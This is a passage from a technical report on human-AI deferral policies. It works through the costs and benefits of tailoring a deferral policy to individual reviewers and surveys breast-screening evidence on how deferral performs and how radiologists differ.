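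Retraining a shared classifier affects every reviewer who uses it, because each deferral policy compares a reviewer with the AI and goes out of date when the AI changes. With 20 reviewers, the operator must either recheck 20 rejectors whenever one person joins or maintain and validate 20 separate classifiers. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes retraining as infeasible for very large pre-trained models. Joint training also gains little when the classifier is already much richer than the rejector, so refitting only the rejector is the sensible default.

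Operators should check which parts of the system a fine-tuning method changes. Tailor and colleagues froze the main image network, but their fine-tuning updated the final layer of both the rejector and the classifier. Fifty answers from a new reviewer could therefore alter the AI's own diagnoses. In another version, they rehearsed the adaptation during training, and in those rehearsals they froze the classifier's final layer and adjusted only the rejector. An operator who wants to keep the AI's existing validation should also freeze that layer when adapting the system to each new reviewer.

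A refitted policy needs a test on cases not used to fit it. Only cases that the old and new policies route differently are informative. For R1 those are the B1 cases, on which the reviewer is right 95% of the time and the AI 85%. If their mistakes are independent, about 112 B1 cases with both answers are enough to detect the improvement with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Adding the 196 for the estimate brings the total to about 308 answers for one case type. The sequential test reduces the number needed for fitting to around 20, so confirmation then requires more answers than fitting. In a clinic, medical-device rules on updates can add to this work.

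With an encoder, the operator doesn't have to refit anything when a new reviewer arrives. They validate the procedure once, on reviewers whose answers weren't used in training, and then rely on it for newcomers. The number of reviewers in that test therefore matters as much as the number of cases. If the policy harms none of 20 held-out reviewers, it could still harm up to 14% of future reviewers, at 95% confidence. Tailor and colleagues used five unseen reviewers in each test population. A small department can't assemble 20 spare radiologists, so it would have to check the policy separately for each of its first few newcomers, using much the same answers that refitting would have required.

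## The break-even calculation

Tailoring pays if the correct decisions it adds while the policy fits the reviewer on duty outnumber those it loses at other times, with enough left over to cover the labelling. The mismatch share, $q$, is the fraction of cases that the system routes by the skills of someone who isn't there, or by skills the reviewer no longer has. On the other $1-q$ of cases, the policy earns the gain $G$. Write $f$ for the cost of fitting the policy, spread over all the cases it routes and measured in errors. Tailoring then beats the average-reviewer policy when

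$$(1-q)\,G \;>\; q\,\Lambda + f.$$

If fitting costs nothing, this simplifies to

$$q \;<\; \frac{G}{G+\Lambda}.$$

In the running example, R1's policy adds 10 correct decisions per 1,000 cases when R1 is on duty and loses 15 when R2 is. R2's break-even share of cases is 10/(10 + 15), or 40%, so tailoring increases the number of correct decisions as long as R2 covers less than that.

To express the fitting cost in errors, the operator has to decide how much staff time they would spend to prevent one error. If the answer is an hour, 20 hours of labelling is equivalent to 20 errors. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) makes the same conversion for machine-learning models in general. It divides the cost of one retraining by the cost of an error times the number of predictions per period. The retraining cost includes computing and the staff who collect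 data and deploy the model.

### Turnover and caseload

Two things put a policy in front of the wrong person. After a handover, the old policy stays in place until someone notices and refits it, and during a reviewer's tenure other people cover some of the shifts. If the delay before refitting is $d$, the tenure is $T$ and cover staff handle a share $s$ of the cases, then roughly

$$q \approx \frac{d}{T}+s.$$

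This slightly overstates $q$, because it counts cover shifts during the delay twice.

Suppose 1,000 cases a week arrive on the shifts assigned to R1's post, including those the AI decides. Cover staff like R2 handle 10% of the cases, and refitting takes four weeks. Fitting and checking the policy takes 308 selected answers for each of the two hard case types, or about 21 hours in total at two minutes a case. Suppose also that saving an hour of this work is worth as much as avoiding one error.

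| | Tenure of 100 weeks | Tenure of 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Cases routed | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Mismatch share $q$ | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Correct decisions gained while matched | 860 | 50 |
| Correct decisions lost while mismatched | 210 | 75 |
| Fitting cost, in errors | 21 | 21 |
| Net result | +629 | −46 |

Fitting costs the same in both cases, but that cost is 2% of the gain in the long tenure and 42% in the short one. Even if labels were free, tailoring would not be worthwhile in the short tenure, because $q$ is above 0.4.

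With $n$ cases a week and a total fitting cost of $F$ errors, the shortest tenure that pays is

$$T^{*}=\frac{d\,(G+\Lambda)+F/n}{G-s\,(G+\Lambda)}.$$

If cover staff handle a share of $G/(G+\Lambda)$ or more, no tenure is long enough for tailoring to break even. In the example, $T^*$ depends on the caseload and the delay as follows.

| Cases a week | Shortest tenure that pays, four-week delay | The same, one-week delay |
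|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 200 | 27 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 50 | 69 weeks | 59 weeks |

Operators with high caseloads gain most by refitting sooner, while those with low caseloads gain most by reducing the labelling. The bottom row is probably optimistic, because a low caseload also slows detection. Detecting an unannounced handover to R2 can take about 900 cases, or 18 weeks at 50 cases a week.

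A method that needs no refitting, such as the one in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, can shorten the delay. However, $G$ will be smaller wherever a reviewer's strengths vary within a class, because that method assumes the reviewer is equally good on every case in a class.

Falling back to the average-reviewer policy whenever R1 is absent helps even more, because those cases then bring neither gain nor loss. In the ten-week tenure, half the cases still produce the gain, which adds 50 correct decisions. Subtracting the 21 lost to fitting leaves a net gain of 29, compared with a net loss of 46 without the fallback. With a share $b$ of cases under the fallback, the general condition is $(1-b-q)\,G>q\,\Lambda+f$, where $q$ is now the share of cases with an unnoticed mismatch.

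The fallback also makes refitting take longer to break even. Suppose the operator with 50 cases a week discovers that R2 has replaced R1. Switching from R1's policy to the average-reviewer policy would get 15 more cases right per 1,000 without new labelling. Fitting a policy to R2 would add only another 10 per 1,000, or 0.5 a week, so the 21 hours of labelling would take 42 weeks to break even. Without the fallback, refitting would gain all 25 per 1,000, or 1.25 a week, and break even in about 17 weeks.

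An alarm is therefore a good reason to fall back but not to refit. Regol and colleagues point out, relatedly, that methods that retrain a model whenever they detect a shift in the data work well when retraining takes few resources, but retrain far too often when it takes many.

Regol and colleagues also derive a quick test for whether retraining is worth considering. Let $\alpha$ be the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting a whole period's predictions wrong. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible difference between the error rates of two successive periods' models on the same data. Over $T$ periods, the best schedule contains at most $T-\sqrt{\alpha/\delta}$ retrainings, so if this bound is below one, the model should not be retrained. For the operator with 50 cases a week, $\alpha$ is 0.42 and $\delta$ is 0.025, and the test rules out refitting only if R2 will stay for less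 than about five weeks, whereas the direct calculation gave 17 weeks. The test is lenient because it allows for an old model falling further behind every period, but the gap after a handover stays the same. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a refit is worthwhile.

The harm from an outdated policy also depends on which cases arrive. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines a "staleness cost" by the queries a model receives, so an old model's staleness cost is low while its queries fall far from the region where it errs. Similarly, using R1's policy while R2 is on duty does no harm in a month without B1 cases. An operator should estimate $\Lambda$ from the mix of cases expected during the mismatch, which may differ from the yearly average if cover staff mostly work nights or holidays.

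### When some errors are worse than others

If each error caused by a mismatch weighs $w$ times as much as an error that tailoring avoids, the threshold becomes

$$q<\frac{G}{G+w\Lambda}.$$

At $w=10$, the threshold in the running example drops from 0.4 to 10/160, or 0.0625. Even for the 100-week tenure, where $q$ is 0.14, tailoring stops being worthwhile once $w$ exceeds about 4.

The weight $w$ can exceed 1 because the errors a mismatch causes may differ in kind from those that tailoring avoids. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) studies applications for bank accounts. In its central scenarios, approving one fraudster costs as much as turning away 17.5 honest customers. Suppose missed frauds make up half of the errors from a mismatch, but only a tenth of those that tailoring avoids. Then $w$ is about 3.5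 and the threshold is 0.16.

An operator who knows these costs should measure $G$ and $\Lambda$ in money from the start. The policy should also account for these costs, because a reviewer who makes fewer errors than the AI may still make more expensive ones. Alves and colleagues do this by weighting each training case by the cost of getting it wrong.

The harm from an error also depends on how long it lasts. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a wrong decision on a post as causing harm in every period while people would still see the post. If both errors do equal harm each day, a harmful post that stays up for ten days does ten times as much harm as a wrongful removal corrected on appeal after one. Detecting an error later doesn't limit the harm if nobody can reverse it, as when a missed tumour has spread by the next scan.

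Unnoticed errors do harm for longer, which raises $w$, and delay the discovery of the mismatch, which raises $q$. If outcomes take 13 weeks to arrive, the four-week delay in the example becomes 17 weeks, and $q$ for the 100-week tenure rises from 0.14 to 0.27. Tailoring then fails to break even at any $w$ above about 1.8. Errors caused by a mismatch may also be especially likely to go unnoticed, since a person has already decided the deferred case and colleagues may see less reason to check it.

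$\Lambda$ is also an average over possible replacements, so it can obscure a rare large loss. Suppose nine in ten of R1's replacements would score 88% on B1 and the tenth would score 50%. If R1's policy stays in place, it gains 3 correct decisions per 1,000 with each of the nine and loses 35 with the tenth. The average loss is 0.8, which puts the threshold at 0.93 and makes tailoring look almost free of risk, even though one handover in ten more than triples the error rate on B1, from 15% to 50%. An operator who can't accept that could set $\Lambda$ to the loss in the worst tenth of handovers, which lowers the threshold to 10/45, or 0.22.

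Averaging over cases also hides harm. When R2 works under R1's policy, system accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, but errors on B1 double. If B1 consists of posts in one dialect, the whole loss falls on speakers of that dialect.

Measured results can show the same pattern. When Mou and colleagues extended the session with less accurate annotators, the history-based version lost 1.58 points for annotator 54 but gained 8.17 for annotator 454 and 0.52 for annotator 1004, a mean gain of 2.4 points. The per-step version, which reused its last deferral rule, gained 9.35, 0.81 and 0.20 points. The per-step version is clearly the better choice here because it has both the higher mean and the better worst case. If it had only the better worst case, an operator looking at the mean would have picked the version that harms one annotator's cases.

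### When reviewer time is limited

R1's policy sends a person 100 cases per 1,000 that the AI would otherwise decide, and it does so whether R1 or R2 is on duty. Let $c$ be the cost of one review in errors and $h$ the extra share of cases deferred. The cost $ch$ comes off the gain and adds to the loss, so the threshold becomes

$$q<\frac{G-ch}{G+\Lambda}.$$

At two minutes per review and an hour per error, $ch$ is 3.3 per 1,000 and the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.27. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* counts each consultation as 0.05 of an error in its test with crowd workers' labels, which would lower the threshold to 0.2. Over the 100-week tenure, the extra reviews take 333 hours, compared with 21 for fitting, and reduce the net result from 629 hours to 296. In this example, an operator who plans only for the time spent on labels leaves out most of the hours required.

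A fixed charge for review time makes sense if the operator can buy more of it. If they can't, a limit on deferrals changes the gain itself. Suppose R1 has time for only 40 B1 cases per 1,000. The gain falls to 4 and the loss to 6, so the threshold on $q$ stays at 0.4, but there is less gain to cover the fitting cost. Excluding that charge, the shortest tenure that breaks even rises from 16 weeks to 20.

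A limit on how many cases the reviewer can take can also make tailoring useful where it otherwise adds nothing. Suppose the AI is right on 75% of both hard types, R1 is right on 95% of B1 and 80% of B2, and R2 is right on 80% of B1 and 95% of B2. Both reviewers beat the AI on both types, so without a limit the average-reviewer policy defers all 200 hard cases and tailoring adds nothing. Now suppose the reviewer can take only 100. The reviewers' average accuracy is the same on both types, so the average-reviewer policy doesn't favor either one. If it defers 50 of each to R1, it gains 12.5 correct decisions over the AI alone. A policy fitted to R1 defers 100 B1 cases and gains 20. Tailoring therefore adds 7.5 correct decisions per 1,000 cases, and using R1's policy with R2 loses 7.5 compared with the even split.

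The earlier gain formula applies here if the operator adds $c$ to the AI's accuracy. In this use, $c$ is the margin by which a reviewer must beat the AI to justify a deferral, set so that the number of deferrals just fits the limit. In the example, it is 12.5 points. Tailoring helps on cases where some reviewers beat the AI by more than $c$ and others don't. When the limit is tight, every reviewer may be more accurate than the AI on these cases.

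The delay that reviewing one post causes to others changes through the day. Lykouris and Weng estimate this delay from the queue, and send a post to review only if the expected harm of leaving it to the AI outweighs the delay. They argue that fixed thresholds let the queue overflow at busy times and waste reviewers' time at quiet ones. They prove that relying only on the AI or only on people gives an average excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view. Under their rule, the loss grows only with the square root of that time. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always judge a post correctly, so their model has no differences between reviewers that a tailored policy could use. Adding such differences would make the value of tailoring rise and fall with the queue.

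Alves and colleagues combine error costs, workload limits and individual skill in one system. They train the classifier separately, and a second model estimates the chance that a given analyst will be right on a given case. This second model covers the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input, and needs only one analyst's answer per training case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, maximising the expected number of correct decisions within each analyst's limit for that batch. The operator sets the limits when the cases arrive, so an analyst's day off doesn't require retraining.

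The test used synthetic applications modelled on real ones and nine simulated analysts. A screening model first flagged suspicious applications, and the system then assigned about a tenth of these alerts to each analyst and about a tenth to the classifier. The table gives the cost of errors per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1.

| Alerts raised | False alarms that cost as much as one missed fraud | Random assignment | One model per analyst | One model for the team |
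|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Fewer | 17.5 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| Fewer | 3.5 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| More | 88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| More | 17.5 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| More | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. The team model did significantly better than separate models in five of the six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. More worrying for an operator, the separate models did no better than random assignment in three scenarios, even though they had about 2,900 answers per analyst, far more than most operators will have.

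The researchers attribute the improvement to modelling the team jointly. They may be right, but the two methods also assign cases differently. The separate models filled each analyst's quota one case at a time, while the team model used the batch solver, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. It also doesn't include an average-reviewer policy, and part of the benefit comes from choosing among nine people.

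Evidence on adaptive policies under workload limits is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues used simulated reviewers who tire to compare methods at equal coverage. On two medical and biological image collections with three or four classes, two methods that adapt to the individual reviewer improved only slightly on simpler deferral policies. On a collection with 100 classes, one of these adaptive methods did worse than the simpler policies.

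Alves and colleagues warn that routing cases by skill may send the hardest ones to the best analyst, who would then look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and supply fresh data for the model.

### Choosing between the four policies

The operator can now compare the measured $q$ with the threshold for their $G$, $\Lambda$ and $w$. In the table, "mixed" means that for at least one common type of case, some reviewers outperform the AI by more than the cost of their time and others don't.

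| Reviewers compared with the AI | Tenure and handovers | Labels | Severity of mismatch errors | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, but probably better on cases where the AI is unsure | Any | None available | Any | Confidence-only |
| Not mixed | Any | A sample from the pool | Any | Average-reviewer |
| Mixed | Long, with little cover | Cheap for the caseload | Low or moderate | Reviewer-specific, with a fallback |
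| Mixed | Short, but the login identifies each person | A small context set each, from people who resemble the pool | Low or moderate | Adaptive, with a fallback |
| Mixed | Long, but skill changes during a shift | Answers in time order, with prompt checks | Low or moderate | Adaptive |
| Mixed | Short, or handovers go unrecorded | Expensive | Any | Average-reviewer |
| Mixed | Any | Any | High, or errors stay hidden | Average-reviewer, unless $q$ is far below the weighted threshold |

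An adaptive policy that tracks fatigue benefits more from quick checks than from perfect ones. In the test by Mou and colleagues, immediate feedback on annotator 454's answers added 0.36 points of accuracy. The gain fell to 0.15 when results came only every ten images, and to 0.27 when 30% of the results were wrong. An operator could therefore use a rough check within the hour instead of a panel verdict the next day.

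Most operators will know $G$ and $q$ only roughly. The next table gives the threshold on $q$ for three values of the gain. The loss is fixed at 15 per 1,000, and fitting and reviewer time are not counted.

| Gain per 1,000 cases | $w=1$ | $w=3$ | $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

When all errors count equally, a mistake of 0.1 in $q$ changes the net result by 2.5 correct decisions per 1,000. A mistake in $G$ can easily have a larger effect, because with 20 test cases per reviewer, chance alone can produce an apparent gain of 6 per 1,000. If 6 of the 10 in the example were due to chance, a 100-week tenure would still give a net gain of about 1 per 1,000 after the fitting cost, but also subtracting the cost of the extra reviews would turn that into a loss of about 2. In that case, the operator should spend money on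 more test cases.

At $w=10$, the same mistake in $q$ changes the result by 16 errors per 1,000. Tailoring prevents 2 errors per 1,000 if $q$ is 0.05 but adds nearly 3 if $q$ is 0.08, and few operators could tell from their rota which value is right. More test cases would do little to show whether tailoring helps. Individual logins and an automatic fallback would be more useful because they reduce $q$.

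## Clinical reading

In the main breast-screening trials and studies, developers fitted each system's deferral policy to a national population, a site or a pool of readers, not to an individual radiologist. The policy stays the same whoever is on duty. Breast screening provides most of the evidence because programmes collect large numbers of mammograms (breast X-rays), often have two radiologists read each one, and record both decisions.

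### What developers fit the policies to

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a policy called decision referral. The AI gives each exam a suspicion score, clears exams with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The researchers chose the two thresholds on pooled data from six German sites, then tested the policy on 82,851 exams from two other sites.

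| | Sensitivity (cancers found) | Specificity (healthy women cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but the combination beat both because the AI was very accurate on the exams it scored with confidence. The AI correctly cleared 63.0% of exams without a human. The policy is confidence-only because in use it depends only on the AI's score, although the researchers chose thresholds that worked well with the average reader. The readers were anonymous and the analysis averaged their decisions, so it can't show whether some readers needed different thresholds.

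*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that followed a commercial version of this approach in routine use at 12 German sites, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The developers set the thresholds on past data representative of German screening. The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal and another 1.5% as highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every exam, and those using the software got a warning if they were about to clear a highly suspicious one.

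Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled about the same share of women for further tests either way. The study wasn't randomised, and some radiologists used the software mainly for exams it had tagged normal, so the result depends on a statistical correction. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the effect of a true deferral policy, in which nobody reads the exams tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

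MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, used AI to decide how many radiologists read each exam. One radiologist read low- and intermediate-risk exams and two read high-risk exams, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) reports that high-risk exams were those with a score of 10, the highest the software gives. A rule like this does not depend on which radiologist reads the exam.

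The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the MASAI trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI reduced reading work by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that at an earlier safety check on the first 80,033 women, the rates were 6.1 and 5.1, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. The trial supports using AI to allocate reading work, but it didn't compare different policies for different readers.

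CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, makes more direct use of the clinicians' decisions. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) fitted it to past cases for which they had the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*). CoDoC learns at which scores clinicians do better than the AI and defers cases with those scores. The operator chooses how heavily to weigh missed disease and false alarms. In this report's terms, CoDoC is an average-reviewer policy that uses only the AI's score for each case.

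The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England. With a setting that favoured sensitivity, it sent about a third of exams to a single reader and found 72.6% of cancers, compared with 62.7% for the first reader and 64.9% for the AI. Its specificity was 91.8%, slightly below the reader's 92.8% and the AI's 93.9%. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical, so these results don't come from a deployment.

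CoDoC also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions the researchers hadn't used to fit it. The average gains were 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. Dvijotham and colleagues conclude that CoDoC needs no personalisation for each reader. The result shows that a pooled policy can help everyone on a rota. But the comparison is with readers working without CoDoC, so it doesn't show how much a personal policy would add.

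Their tuberculosis test shows that sometimes no deferral policy based only on the AI's score can help much. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. Deferral brought no significant improvement for the two most accurate systems. The researchers then trained a very flexible policy on the test cases themselves, which gives an upper limit for any such policy, and still found almost nothing to gain. An operator can run the same check on past cases before paying for anyone's labels. The check doesn't rule out a gain from a policy that also uses features of the image.

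A more recent study found that even a policy for all readers may need local adjustment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past exams from five screening services in the UK's National Health Service. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The data at these sites differed enough from the earlier data that the thresholds needed recalibrating. An operator should fix such a problem before tailoring the policy to one reader, because it affects every reader's cases.

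| System | Evidence | What the policy is fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Decision referral (Leibig and colleagues) | Simulation on past exams, Germany | Pooled readers at six sites |
| PRAIM (Eisemann and colleagues) | Routine use, not randomised, Germany | The national screening population |
| MASAI | Randomised trial, Sweden | One score cut-off for all readers |
| CoDoC (Dvijotham and colleagues) | Simulation on past cases, UK, US and Bangladesh | Pooled clinicians at a site or in a workflow |
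| Google's mammography AI | Past exams, then a trial run that didn't affect care, UK | Thresholds for all readers, recalibrated for new sites |

### How much radiologists differ

Radiologists differ enough to make tailoring worth considering. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. Without AI, their sensitivity ranged from 20.0% to 92.7% and their specificity from 81.5% to 99.2%. The middle half spanned 15.3 percentage points in sensitivity and 4.0 in specificity.

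Some of this spread comes from how readily each radiologist reports a finding, rather than from skill. A radiologist who reports a finding on slight suspicion will have higher sensitivity and lower specificity than an equally skilled colleague who waits for clearer signs. Chance also adds to the spread, because each radiologist read only 60 patients' X-rays and few of those showed any given finding.

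The radiologists also differed in how they responded to AI help. This matters in systems like those in PRAIM and MASAI, where the reader sees the AI's output, because a policy fitted to someone's unaided reading may not match how well they read with the software. Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance between the radiologist's stated probability and the reference probability, on a scale of 0 to 100. With AI help, the change in individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase. Their unaided errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points.

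Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. Unaided skill was a poor predictor too. It looked like a good one when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, because a radiologist who did badly by chance without AI seemed both unskilled and greatly helped. The link was no longer significant when they measured skill and benefit on separate cases.

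The AI's errors had a clearer effect, as radiologists did worse when its prediction was inaccurate. This suggests that knowing when the AI is wrong may be more useful than knowing which radiologist is reading the case.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, partly disagrees about skill. He analysed a larger set of 227 radiologists from the same data and added a second trait, calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 points more from AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more.

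These links are too weak to support a personal policy. AI raised the average from 90.09% to 90.61%, a gain of 0.52 percentage points, and the gain varied between individual radiologist-patient pairs with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Neither link was significant when Martin restricted the analysis to a group of 140 radiologists that may match the one in the earlier study.

Two reviews of other kinds of imaging give mixed results on seniority. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), which covers three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found that junior clinicians working with AI did worse than senior ones, but only after adjusting for the type of scan. Experience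 is therefore a poor guide to how much someone will gain from AI, though it may roughly indicate how well they read, as the gap between new and experienced breast-screening readers also suggests.

The experiment that produced the chest X-ray data also gives a reason to prefer deferral over showing everyone the AI's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, the best design usually gives a case either to the AI or to an unaided human. The operator of such a system needs to know only how well each radiologist reads alone, which is easier to measure than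 how each responds to the AI.

### Whether the differences last

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 389 radiologists in an American hospital system after the system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The study covers 117,063 scans interpreted in ordinary practice.

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its flags as carefully. The agreement figures can't be used to tell which. Either way, a policy fitted to how a radiologist handled the AI's flags in the first year would have been out of date in the second.

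Radiologists still differed from one another after five years of use. Some rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them, and neither habit was clearly related to experience. An operator could reasonably wait until behaviour settles before measuring individuals. But setting a policy requires knowing how often each radiologist was right, and the data only show how often each one agreed with the AI. A radiologist who rejects half of the positive findings may be catching the AI's mistakes or missing clots.

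Each radiologist also reads too few of these scans to justify the labelling for a policy that covers only this type. The average rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, but even the higher rate is only about 125 a year. In the running example, a tailored policy has to prevent 21 errors to make up for the effort of fitting it. With the example's other figures unchanged, the radiologist would have to stay for about 23 years to reach that number.

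### Rare disease and slow estimates

Breast-screening readers handle far more exams. In PRAIM, two radiologists initially read each woman's mammogram, so the 119 radiologists averaged about 4,700 readings a year each. Only about 29 of those were of women in whom the programme found cancer.

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a review of mammography studies, reports cancer in 0.64% to 0.71% of exams, counting only cancers found at screening. Estimating a sensitivity near 85% to within 5 percentage points takes about 196 cancers, or roughly 28,000 to 31,000 ordinary exams. One radiologist reading 4,700 exams a year would need six to seven years to read that many. About a third of the women in PRAIM had dense breasts, which are harder to read, so a separate estimate for them would take around 20 years.

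Specificity is much quicker to measure, because nearly every exam is of a healthy woman. Estimating a radiologist's specificity of 93.4% to within 2 points takes about 590 such exams, or less than seven weeks of reading. After a few months, the operator can see clearly from the records who raises few false alarms but can learn little about who misses cancers. A policy fitted to these records could favour radiologists who clear too many women.

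Judging the system by unweighted accuracy makes this problem worse. When 6.2 women in 1,000 have cancer, a reader who clears everyone is right 99.4% of the time, more often than any reader in the studies above. An operator therefore has to weight missed cancers more heavily than false alarms, as CoDoC allows.

Even pooled policies need many cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted their UK policy on 12,169 exams, including 243 cancers. One radiologist would take more than eight years to see that many cancers. They also adapted CoDoC to a new American site with only 40 local cases, but the site's readers contributed to those cases jointly. Testing on an archive set with many cancers, such as those used to test UK screening readers, is the only practical way to measure an individual reader within a year.

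### When the right answer arrives

Further tests usually reveal a radiologist's false alarm within weeks. A missed cancer can go undetected until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. In England women attend screening every three years, and both studies of UK mammograms followed women for 39 months. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many cancers appeared between screening rounds.

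A reader's measured sensitivity depends heavily on whether the count includes these later cancers. The German radiologists found 87.2% of cancers when researchers counted only those found by screening. With 39 months of follow-up, the first reader found 62.7% in the UK data used for CoDoC and 43.7% in the later NHS study. Much of the gap probably comes from which cancers count as missed, although the countries and readers also differ.

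Some of the later cancers weren't mistakes by the reader. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women whose cancer appeared between rounds could see signs of it in only 31.1% of cases. Counting the other 68.9% as errors makes every reader look worse and adds noise to comparisons between them. Leaving out all later cancers means that a tumour both readers overlooked never counts against either of them. To compare individuals fairly, an operator would need a panel to decide which of these cancers a good reader could have seen, which takes more radiologist time.

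### Double reading as a safeguard

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes. In Germany, the two normally read independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the exam with a senior colleague before deciding whether to recall the woman.

A second reader protects women from most of the harm of a mismatched policy. Suppose a policy fitted to a departed radiologist defers exams to a replacement who finds 70% of the cancers in them, when the AI would find 85%. For every 100 cancers in those exams, the replacement misses 15 more than the AI would. If a second reader independently finds 85% of cancers, the programme misses only about two of those 15. In practice, both readers tend to miss the same faint tumours, so the protection is weaker.

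A second reader reduces the benefit of tailoring and the loss from a poorly matched policy by the same proportion. If a better-matched policy helps one radiologist find ten more cancers, the other would already have found most of them. Fitting the policy still takes the same amount of work.

Double reading also gives faster feedback. When one radiologist clears an exam, the other flags it and a biopsy confirms cancer, the service learns of the first reader's miss within months. With one reader, the same miss may go undiscovered for years. A system like the one in MASAI, which sends low-risk exams to a single reader, loses both the protection and the feedback on those exams. Operators have a reason to accept this, since a shortage of breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries.

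Fitting a policy to each pair of readers would be impractical. The 119 radiologists in PRAIM worked in 547 combinations. The average combination read exams from 844 women, about five of whom would have a cancer that screening could find.

### Updating a regulated device

The AI, like the reader, can change after a deferral policy is fitted. During the 20 months of PRAIM, the software was updated ten times, and three of those updates changed the AI models. A new version can shift the scores the policy depends on. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one mammography product and found that the newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. For cancers that appeared between screening rounds, the share hardly changed.

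A service has to recheck every deferral policy when the model it was built on changes. A typical PRAIM site had about ten radiologists, so three model changes would require about 30 checks for personal policies, compared with three for an average-reviewer policy. The checks take less work if the service has kept each radiologist's answers on an archive set. As long as the radiologists' skill hasn't changed, it can run the new model on the same exams and compare its results with those answers, without asking anyone to read the exams again.

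Device rules add paperwork and testing to any change in how the system decides. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its device, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Fitting a rejector to each new radiologist might suit such a plan, because the procedure repeats and the manufacturer can set the test in advance. Retraining the classifier for each person would be much harder to justify. In the European Union, the body that certified a device generally has to approve changes that could affect its safety or performance, which could well include changing which exams the AI decides alone.

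Dvijotham and colleagues point out that regulation, intellectual property or engineering constraints often prevent a hospital from modifying its AI model. They designed CoDoC to need only the model's scores, so a hospital can change the deferral rule without modifying the model.

### A break-even example for a screening service

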